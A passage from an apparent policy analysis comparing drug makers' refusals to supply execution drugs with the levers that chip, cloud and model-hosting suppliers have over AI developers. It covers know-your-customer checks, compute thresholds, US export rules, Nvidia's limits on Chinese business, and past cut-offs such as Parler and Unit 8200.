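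The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed them on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal describes this as the last approval needed to attach them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

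A location check would help a seller keep its chips out of a country, but it would not show what a chip in a permitted country was doing. Reporting a chip's location also does not switch the chip off.

### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that cloud access is much easier to control than chip exports, because the provider can see how much each customer uses and can shut off access at any time. They noted that no US rule then required cloud companies to verify who was renting advanced chips. They proposed know-your-customer checks, like those in banking, to verify who a buyer is and what the product is for. The checks would apply only above a set amount of compute. Providers would keep records, report customers that matched high-risk profiles, and turn away those the government named.

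Heim and colleagues worked out the technical side the following year. Both papers are early proposals, but they rely mostly on information that providers already collect. A cloud company typically has a customer's name, payment details, tax number and internet addresses. Customers can fake much of this, so Heim and colleagues suggest adopting banks' enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the customer. This would be too expensive to do for every small business with a website, but it is feasible for the few customers that rent enough machines to train a frontier model.

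The US government took up part of the idea. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train very large models, and in early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers. The rule was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has since turned to export law. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills that Scott backed, targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Egan and Heim had advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access because they expected customers to move to Chinese or other foreign providers, where US officials could not see what they were doing.

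### Measuring and classifying the work

Once a provider knows its customer, it can estimate how much computing the customer does. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form it multiplies four numbers:

C = N × P × u × t

Here C is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications), N the number of chips, P each chip's peak speed in operations per second, u the share of that peak actually used, and t the time in seconds. The provider already records N and t for billing, and they are hard for a customer to falsify.

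The executive order set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed. That looks somewhat high. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so by the formula about 38,000 chips would be enough. The formula gives an upper limit on the computing used by any single job, since a customer may leave chips idle or run several small jobs. A provider can refine the estimate using counters on the chips, the flow of data in and out of their memory, and the electricity they draw.

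Workload classification means working out what kind of job the machines are doing. Training a large model is recognisable because tens of thousands of accelerators run at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data with one another in regular ways, with little traffic to the outside internet. Serving a model to users looks different because requests arrive from outside. In six interviews, cloud companies large and small told the researchers that they often already collect data on these patterns to help customers run jobs more efficiently.

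Classifiers have done well in tests. One trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at a university computing centre distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are messier and that a 5 percent error rate may be far too high. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 large jobs are frontier training runs and a classifier is right 95 percent of the time about every kind of job, it will flag nine or ten of the real ones and about 50 harmless jobs, so around five out of six alarms will be false. Heim and colleagues therefore propose asking customers to declare what they are running, using the classifier to check the declarations, and examining doubtful cases more closely.

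A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it between two cloud companies so that neither sees a run above the threshold, just as money launderers split a large payment to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Providers can check how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, which would reveal a customer using a frontier-sized cluster for a short time. Catching the whole scheme would still require providers to share information. Detection would be even harder if the provider and the developer were the same company or close partners, since both would profit from a false report.

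Cloud companies generally cannot see a customer's code or data. They design their systems this way, and customers would be unlikely to accept anything else. Some newer chips have a sealed area where a program can run without the provider seeing it and produce proof of a particular fact, such as that the customer ran a certain safety test. As of 2024, nobody had fully proven these methods in commercial use.

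### Suspending a customer

Cloud companies routinely cut off accounts. They can also take away some of a customer's machines, slow a job, or hold it until the customer provides a document, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Because they rent out computing power and keep control of the machines, they don't need a court to order anything returned. McKesson did need a court order to recover its vecuronium from Arkansas, and its effort failed at that step.

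Cutting off one model is much harder. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not do it without inspecting the customer's code or data, although some technical work might make it possible. A suspension stops the work on the provider's machines, but the developer keeps any copies of its model stored elsewhere and can resume if it finds other machines.

### Model hosts

A company that hosts a model for customers can see more than one that only rents out machines. It knows which model is running because it loaded the model itself. Users' requests and the model's answers also pass through its systems, although privacy promises may limit what it reads. It can block a user or stop serving the model almost immediately.

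Once someone downloads open weights, the host can no longer see how that copy is used or shut it off. The host can count downloads and delete the file from its own site, but it cannot recall copies people already have. When the drug maker Naari asked Nebraska to return its thiopental, the state had a specific set of vials to give back. By contrast, anyone who downloads a model can copy it and put it online elsewhere. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A takedown is therefore most effective in the first hours after publication, when few people have a copy.

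Running a model that large takes expensive servers, so many who download one will have to rent the servers. A cloud company could in principle refuse to run the model, but it usually can't tell which model a customer has loaded.

### Why size is a poor guide to danger

A cloud company could refuse to serve a particular AI developer, as drug makers refused to supply prisons, without using any classifiers. Stopping only dangerous models while still serving everyone else is harder, because a model that can help design a pathogen may take as many chips and weeks to train as one that translates novels.

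Lawmakers have used the amount of training compute as a rough proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations posed systemic risks, and California adopted 10²⁶ in its 2025 law on frontier developers. Both laws put duties on developers, not on their suppliers. Heim and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that new abilities and their risks tend to appear first in models that need a great deal of compute. Few customers use that much, so a provider can ignore nearly all of them.

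But the paper says that governments must keep revising any threshold, because better algorithms make powerful models cheaper to train. It suggests adding other signs of risk, such as training on biological sequences, a very large number of users, or the ability to act with little supervision. A cloud company can estimate only some of these from outside.

By late 2026, the 10²⁶ threshold no longer covered every frontier model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. That count includes reinforcement learning, a later training stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code, according to a clarification from Anthropic noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).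 The forum user backslashN called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only smaller, unmonitored ones. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

Given Nesov's point, a threshold of 10²⁶ may still catch the very largest models, but it misses others that were at the frontier a few months earlier. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less". By the same arithmetic, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations needs only about 11,400 H100s for 90 days. More companies can rent out a cluster of that size, and more of their customers have ordinary reasons to want one.

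Lowering the threshold would bring in more harmless work, and even a perfect count would miss much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and of AI's share of the work of building new systems. He would also let independent evaluators into the company, but a chip seller or cloud company can do none of this from outside.

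The developer's own records could fill some of the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the things the company thinks the public should know. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job by type and chip-hours. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66 percent of a company's compute in normal times and 20 percent if the company agrees to slow down. They concede that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they are right, a supplier could make such an audit a condition of sale, as Pfizer did with its certificate of medical use.

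### How many suppliers would have to agree

To make the Herfindahl-Hirschman index more intuitive, economists divide 10,000 by it, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The table below shows this number for Akimitsu's figures and for the two American makers of pentobarbital.

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 10,000 | 1 |
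| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI accelerators | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Fast memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Pentobarbital (US makers) | at least 5,000 | at most 2 |

The accelerator figure is the square of the leading firm's 86 percent share. Accelerators have the fewest suppliers, and those suppliers can see the least. One or two companies could cut off new accelerators but would hardly know how existing ones were being used. Cloud companies know far more but would have to act together. If seven of them each had an independent 95 percent chance of refusing a developer, all seven would refuse, and so block the developer, about 70 percent of the time.

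Market share is only a rough guide to who could supply a frontier training run. The nine leading operators of giant data centres named by Heim and colleagues are Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Bytedance. Some of these use most of their machines themselves, and neoclouds are also possible suppliers. Hosting an open-weight model takes much less equipment than such a run, so many more companies can do it.

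### Drugs, chips, rented compute and hosted models compared

| | Execution drug | Chip | Rented compute | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier revoke it? | No, though it expires | No, but new stock and support can stop | Yes, almost at once | Yes if the host runs it, no after a download |
| Can the supplier see its use? | Usually, from the buyer's name | Location at most | Amount and type of work, rarely its content | Closely if the host runs it, not after a download |
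| How many capable suppliers? | Two US makers, plus compounding pharmacies | One dominant designer and a few rivals | Perhaps a dozen for the largest runs | Many |
| Does a cut-off harm other users? | Not if only prisons lose it | Little at first | Yes, if the developer's services go down | Only those who can't switch to another host |

Suppliers can most easily cut off rented compute, but a suspension could also do the most immediate harm to bystanders. Lundbeck could refuse a prison's order and still fill a hospital's, but a cloud company that closes a developer's account may stop both a training run and a service that schools and hospitals use. Taking away half the machines would be less disruptive, but the developer would decide what to run on the rest and might keep training and cut service to its users instead. A provider with a good classifier for telling training from other work could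 shut off only the training, but it would still have to guess which training runs were dangerous.

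## Chip and cloud suppliers that have refused customers

Chip and cloud companies have already refused customers. Most of the refusals described here shut out Chinese companies, and the US government prompted them. In other cases, staff and journalists pressured the supplier, or the supplier followed its own policy.

### Megaspeed

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, on its "no sell" list. US investigators had suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed was breaking export controls. A month before the listing, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The timing suggests that this request prompted Nvidia to act, though Nvidia may have had other reasons.

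The government's own ban came 17 months after Nvidia's refusal. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its entity list, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

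Nvidia's list applied only to Nvidia's own sales, while the entity list bars any seller from supplying Megaspeed with American chips. Neither list deprived Megaspeed of the chips it already had. In November 2026 ABC News still described Megaspeed as providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

### The January rule on H200 sales

In January 2026 the US government relaxed a restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would deny any licence, but it agreed to consider applications case by case for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, set out what an exporter has to show in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

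The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale. It must confirm that no military user will receive the chips or use them remotely, and pass on the buyer's description of its know-your-customer checks. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

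The rule also limits volume. If U is the total computing power of a given chip model shipped to customers in the United States, and C the total shipped to China and Macau, then

C ≤ 0.5 × U

so China and Macau can receive at most a third of the combined supply.

These conditions resemble Pfizer's certificate of medical use, but they extend to the buyer's own customers. Pfizer asked the buyer what it would do with the drugs, while the H200 exporter has to find out who those customers are. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to transfer the weights of any model trained on them to a user not listed in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Drug makers had no reason to impose a similar condition, since an execution produces nothing that another prison could use.

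The bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. The Chinese government also objected to these chips and had banned foreign ones from state-funded data centres a few months earlier, so some possible buyers could not buy them whatever Washington decided.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they had needed a licence to supply these operations since November 2023. But a Chinese developer could avoid this requirement by renting chips that a foreign company owned. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling access to computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on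 Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Nvidia's limits on its cloud partners

Nvidia began to restrict this rental business before the law required it. By July 2026 it had drawn up a white list of buyers in Asia and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia builds a white list* that more than half of Nvidia's previous customers there failed to qualify, and attributes the new restrictions to pressure from Washington. Rejected customers could reapply if they made changes, so Nvidia was using the threat of refusal to change how its customers behaved.

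In August Nvidia reportedly told some cloud companies that they could lease its chips only to customers it approved. These companies were in a programme in which Nvidia guaranteed them minimum revenue. Some objected, and the arrangement raised antitrust worries inside Nvidia, according to a press report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

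On 3 November the *Financial Times*, citing five sources, reported a broader limit under which Nvidia had told cloud companies that they must sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales staff passed on the requirement by word of mouth, and it applied only to new contracts. The company neither confirmed nor denied the story at the time. Foreign cloud companies were unhappy, and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the comment "It will definitely hurt business".

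Like Fresenius with propofol, Nvidia acted before a government did. But its limit was much looser: it let distributors sell up to 49 percent of their Nvidia products to the restricted customers, while Fresenius barred its distributors from selling any propofol to prisons.

Limiting the share of a cloud company's business that comes from Chinese customers also does little to limit how much computing a Chinese developer can get. A provider with 100,000 accelerators could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and still comply. By the estimate given earlier, about 38,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

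It is also unclear what the 51 percent referred to. Stan's article mentions services, Udinmwen's mentions revenue, and later coverage mentions the number of chips rented. The choice of measure can change whether a company complies. If a company rents 55 chips to Chinese customers at $6 an hour and 45 to others at $8, the non-Chinese customers provide 52 percent of its revenue but rent only 45 percent of its chips, so it would meet the requirement only if the 51 percent referred to revenue. A written contract would normally settle this.

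### The November rule on remote access

Within days Nvidia's links to China had become a political scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, but returned later that month. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which allowed it to skip the usual prior notice and comment. The rule took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

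The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Russia and Iran. Anyone who knows that advanced chips will go to such a data centre needs a licence to export them, re-export them or transfer them within a country. These details come mainly from a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

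"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. To get a chip's score, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

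The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so 760 of them would take about twelve years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Even a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take nearly four years. The licence requirement therefore starts far below the size of a frontier training cluster, even though Kaplan found that many frontier models need less computing than people assumed.

A cloud company might try to stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources and work as a unit, and training one large model across several sites usually requires them to do so. Serving a finished model to users is easier to divide between unconnected sites, so the rule probably restricts training more than serving. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether to keep the machines that serve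 Chinese customers separate.

The rule's licence requirement can apply after chips are first sold. If a data centre's owner bought chips for other customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company, the requirement can apply to that change of use, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original purchase. By contrast, a drug maker's contract with a wholesaler did not bind the prison that later obtained the drug.

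Much depends on what the seller knows, as with B. Braun's contracts, which told distributors not to "knowingly" supply executions. But a seller cannot avoid responsibility by not asking questions, because the rule requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

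Data centres that were already above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue serving these customers. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt. The rule also formally repealed most of a 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration had never enforced the 2025 rule.

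### Resellers that refused all Chinese business

On 26 November CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had gone further than Nvidia or the government by telling neoclouds they would get no chips if they planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, notes that CNBC had two sources, so it is hard to tell how many sellers took this position.

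Resellers that refused every customer with Chinese business probably wanted to avoid having to measure anything. A reseller cannot easily check whether a neocloud in Malaysia is renting 700 chips or 800 to Chinese companies, or whether it has linked two of its data centres. With a blanket refusal, it only has to ask whether the neocloud has any Chinese business. Hospira showed the same caution when it gave up thiopental altogether because it could not promise Italy that none would reach a prison.

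The *Financial Times* reported the same day that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary (*Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). The halt affected many buyers besides Chinese companies, since a Malaysian university or bank waiting for a server could also lose its place in the queue.

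After the rule took effect, owners of the affected machines quickly looked for other customers. Thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, went on sale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres began seeking American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month, to $7.19 an hour. So far, the restrictions seem to have moved computing power from Chinese customers to other AI developers more than they have reduced the total.

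It is less clear how the Chinese developers responded. Nvidia's own limit did not apply to existing contracts, and the February deadline gave larger providers three months to seek a licence, so many developers may not yet have lost access. Chinese buyers could also get smuggled chips at a high price.

In *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, published on 30 November, Faisal (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia had begun requiring neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needed before it allocated any chips. Nvidia could also take back chips if the data centre they were meant for fell behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published these terms, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the government's rules.

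### How the terms compare with drug makers' controls

Nvidia and its resellers have adopted most of the methods that drug makers used after 2011.

| Method | Drug makers | Chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve fewer companies | Fresenius kept 14 propofol distributors | Nvidia dropped more than half of its previous customers in three Asian markets |
| Restrict resale | Pfizer's wholesalers promised not to supply executions | Nvidia limited the Chinese share, and some resellers allowed none |
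| Check before shipping | Lundbeck reviewed every order | Nvidia reportedly requires customer lists |
| Check after the sale | Companies could review distributors' sales | Nvidia requires monitoring software in some data centres |
| Punish breaches | Fresenius withheld propofol from Morris & Dickson | Nvidia can withhold the next allocation of chips |

Nvidia has more leverage than the drug makers in most of these respects. It can demand more information because neoclouds compete for its chips, whereas a wholesaler that lost one sedative could usually sell another. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a monitoring programme that cloud companies had to join to qualify as official partners, so a company that declined could lose that status as well as a shipment.

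Nvidia's written commitments may be weaker than the drug makers'. Lundbeck and Pfizer put their restrictions in writing, so a judge could read what they had prohibited. A neocloud that exceeded a limit it had heard from a salesperson could plausibly argue that it had misunderstood. Nvidia may have preferred to keep the limit informal while the US government was still deciding what to require. Now that the November rule is in force, the government can penalise at least some of the same conduct without relying on Nvidia's contracts.

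Drug makers objected only to executions and still let prisons buy medicines for sick prisoners. The chip restrictions usually depend on the customer's nationality, so a Chinese company that wants to design medicines faces the same limits as one that wants to train a frontier model. A seller can check a company's headquarters much more easily than what it does with its chips, but this makes the refusal broader than the drug makers needed.

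### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Some Microsoft employees, under the name No Azure for Apartheid, had already been protesting for more than a year to get the company to end all its work for the Israeli military.

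Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity. The protesters got much less than they had asked for, but Microsoft did stop supplying services for the use that the journalists had exposed.

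Microsoft's refusal is the recent case closest to what the drug makers did. The company objected to what its customer was doing, not where the customer was from, and its terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data, out of respect for customers' privacy. It might never have learned of the surveillance without the journalists, who had sources inside the Israeli military. Lundbeck had likewise learned from reporters that Oklahoma was using its pentobarbital.

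The unit probably kept its archive despite the refusal. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after that article, which gave the unit time to copy its files. An AI developer that expected its cloud provider to cut it off could copy a model's weights in the same way.

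### Amazon and Parler

On 9 January 2021 Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would suspend the company's cloud account the following night. Many users had posted threats on Parler around the attack on the US Capitol three days earlier. Amazon had sent Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence and did not believe the company could remove such material quickly enough. An employee group had publicly called on Amazon to drop the network, and Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores.

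Parler went offline when Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler sued, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. The site returned on 15 February, after about five weeks offline, with another host, SkySilk. It needed only one company willing to host it, much as a prison needed only one pharmacy willing to supply execution drugs.

The two outcomes differed partly because of how much notice each customer had, but also because Unit 8200 belonged to a wealthy government, while many companies wanted to avoid having Parler as a customer. Still, the cases suggest that a cloud company can cause a serious interruption by acting suddenly, but a much smaller one if the customer expects the cut-off. A frontier developer would probably take longer than Parler to recover from a sudden cut-off, because few other hosts have tens of thousands of accelerators to spare.

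### Anthropic and Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic did not offer its Claude models in China, but Chinese companies could sometimes use them through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operated, that were more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other places where it did not offer its services.

No law required Anthropic to do this. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude to improve their own models, including by training on its answers, and that this work would help the Chinese military. These security concerns coincided with a commercial interest in slowing competitors. Drug makers were seldom suspected of that motive, because they did not compete with the prisons they refused to supply.

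Anthropic refused access to a finished model, which is easier to replace than a supply of chips. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, almost immediately offered to help Claude's users switch to its own models. Some customers may have found Zhipu's models less capable, but they could keep working. A company that lost access to tens of thousands of chips would have far fewer replacements to choose from.

### Model hosts

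Model hosts have mostly removed models because of the content the models produce. In June 2022 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, disabled downloads of the language model GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and machine learning researcher, had trained it on posts from one of the internet's most abusive forums. He had also let it post there through automated accounts, and other researchers objected. People could still find copies elsewhere.

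A host's own suppliers can also put pressure on it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-making models, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. Users had made pornography with many of these models. Two months later the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another host.

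Neither case involved a frontier model. The Civitai models were small additions to existing image generators, and volunteers could copy them at almost no cost.

### Refusals on safety grounds

None of the suppliers in these cases refused a frontier developer because they thought its models were too dangerous. This is the main gap in the analogy with execution drugs. Drug makers objected to a specific act, and they knew which customers would carry it out. Nvidia and its resellers restricted Chinese companies under pressure from the US government. Microsoft and Amazon objected to surveillance and to threats of violence, both of which had already happened. Anthropic came closest, because it was worried about what other developers would build, but it excluded companies based on Chinese ownership, not on their safety practices.

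If Nvidia collects a list of each neocloud's customers and the capacity they need, it will know which developers plan to use the most chips. It could then ask those developers for a safety audit before allocating any chips, much as it has reportedly asked neoclouds to limit their Chinese business. Nvidia imposed that limit before the law required it, which suggests that a dominant chip seller can set its own conditions and make customers take them seriously. But the government wanted tighter restrictions at the time, and Nvidia would have far less political protection if it tried to restrict an American developer that the government wanted to succeed.

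## What refusing would cost a chip or cloud supplier

A supplier under pressure to refuse a customer has to weigh what selling costs it against what refusing costs it. Refusing pays when

R + L + E > P + F

Here R is the harm the sale is likely to do to the company's reputation, L is the sale's expected legal cost, and E is what the company would give up to avoid taking part in something it thinks wrong. P is the profit it loses by refusing, and F is any penalty for refusing, such as a lost government contract. Few executives would put a number on all five, and E is hard to guess. But sales figures give a fair idea of P, which differs greatly between the two industries.

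### What drug makers gave up

States executed 47 people in 2025. If every execution had used 5 grams of pentobarbital, prisons would have needed 235 grams, enough for about 1,200 to 1,600 ordinary injections. That is one injection a year for every four or five of the around 6,000 hospitals in the United States. At the hospital price of about $1,500 a vial, that amount would have cost between $141,000 and $353,000, depending on whether a vial held 2.5 grams or one. Backup doses might double that cost, but many of the executions used other drugs.

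Propofol sales to prisons would have mattered even less to Fresenius. American hospitals gave the drug up to 50 million times a year, so 47 executions, each using 30 times the medical dose, would have taken about 0.003 percent of the supply.

Drug makers also faced few penalties for refusing, although a wholesaler with other state business, like McKesson in Arkansas, had more to lose. But their own objections were not enough to make them act. According to statements collected by Reprieve, Abbott, whose hospital drug business later became Hospira, had asked prisons by December 2001 not to use its thiopental, but prisons went on using it for most of a decade. Campaigners, investors and European governments then raised R and L until they outweighed the small cost of policing distributors.

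The same reasoning helps explain why some compounding pharmacies kept selling. In March 2015, their trade body discouraged members from supplying executions, but an order worth $275,000 is trivial to Pfizer and may be a large part of a small pharmacy's yearly profit. Secrecy laws also kept R small.

### What Nvidia could lose

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, 93 percent of it from data centres, and made an operating profit of $77.5 billion. Lundbeck could have lost all its pentobarbital sales and still kept more than 99 percent of its revenue, but Nvidia has no comparable business outside data centres.

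A few buyers account for much of this revenue. In the first half of its financial year, Nvidia got 16, 15 and 13 percent of its revenue from three direct customers (Nvidia, 2026). The smallest of the three spent about $23 billion in those six months. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75 percent, losing that customer would have cost the company about $17 billion in gross profit. That is roughly 50,000 times the most that prisons would have paid for a year's supply of pentobarbital at hospital prices.

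It is harder to tell how much Nvidia depends on any one AI developer, because a direct customer may be a server maker that builds for several. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* says Nvidia increasingly depends on a handful of buyers for its sales. But its largest direct customer provided 16 percent of revenue in the quarter to July, while a year earlier two customers had provided 23 and 16 percent. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*, reports that customers other than hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, provide about half of Nvidia's data centre business. Figures in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) give a share of 44 percent for the October quarter. Some of that business still comes indirectly from hyperscalers, because they also rent from neoclouds.

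The $17 billion is an upper limit, because Nvidia could sell the refused chips to somebody else. Suppose the lost sale is worth V, the gross margin is m, and Nvidia can resell a share s of the chips at the same price. The profit it gives up is then

P = m × V × (1 − s)

If the supplier resells 90 percent of the chips it withholds, its loss falls from $17 billion to $1.7 billion. Nvidia said in August that it was short of supply, so it could probably have resold a large share at the time. The company has also shown that it can do without one large market. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after October while assuming that it would sell no data centre computing chips in China.

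If Nvidia refused to sell chips to one frontier developer, the most likely buyers would be other frontier developers. Nvidia would lose little revenue, and the refusal would mostly change who trained the next model. To reduce frontier training overall, Nvidia would have to refuse all the large developers at once, and few other buyers could replace them. Drug makers never faced this problem because they could refuse every prison and still sell to every hospital.

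A general refusal would also leave Nvidia with orders it had already placed. Its commitments to suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between July and October. Some of these agreements allow cancellation or delay, but Nvidia would still need customers for many chips.

### Money tied up in the customers

Nvidia has also invested in its customers and guaranteed some of their bills. According to Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion*, Morgan Stanley called this business "balance sheet-as-a-service" because Nvidia was funding some of the big customers it depended on. The amounts below come from Nvidia's report for the quarter to July, which also covers the Ohio guarantee Nvidia signed in August.

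| Tie | Amount | How refusing a developer could cost Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies | $99 billion | The developer, or a neocloud serving it, could lose value |
| Further investments promised | $25 billion | Nvidia might have to put money into a weakened company |
| Guarantee of leases for OpenAI in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Nvidia would owe part of the rent and power bills if OpenAI defaulted |
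| Promises to rent neoclouds' unused capacity | $36 billion | Nvidia could end up paying for machines that the developer left idle |

These sums overstate what Nvidia would lose by refusing any one developer. The shares are in companies of several kinds, and the Ohio guarantee takes effect in stages, with the first expected by Nvidia in the financial year beginning in early 2028. Still, gains on shares already made up about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax income in the first half of the year.

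The Ohio agreement makes refusal especially awkward for Nvidia. In return for the guarantee, the site will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. If Nvidia stopped supplying OpenAI there, it could leave the buildings without the machines they were meant for and then have to help pay for the buildings, whereas no drug maker had guaranteed a prison's rent.

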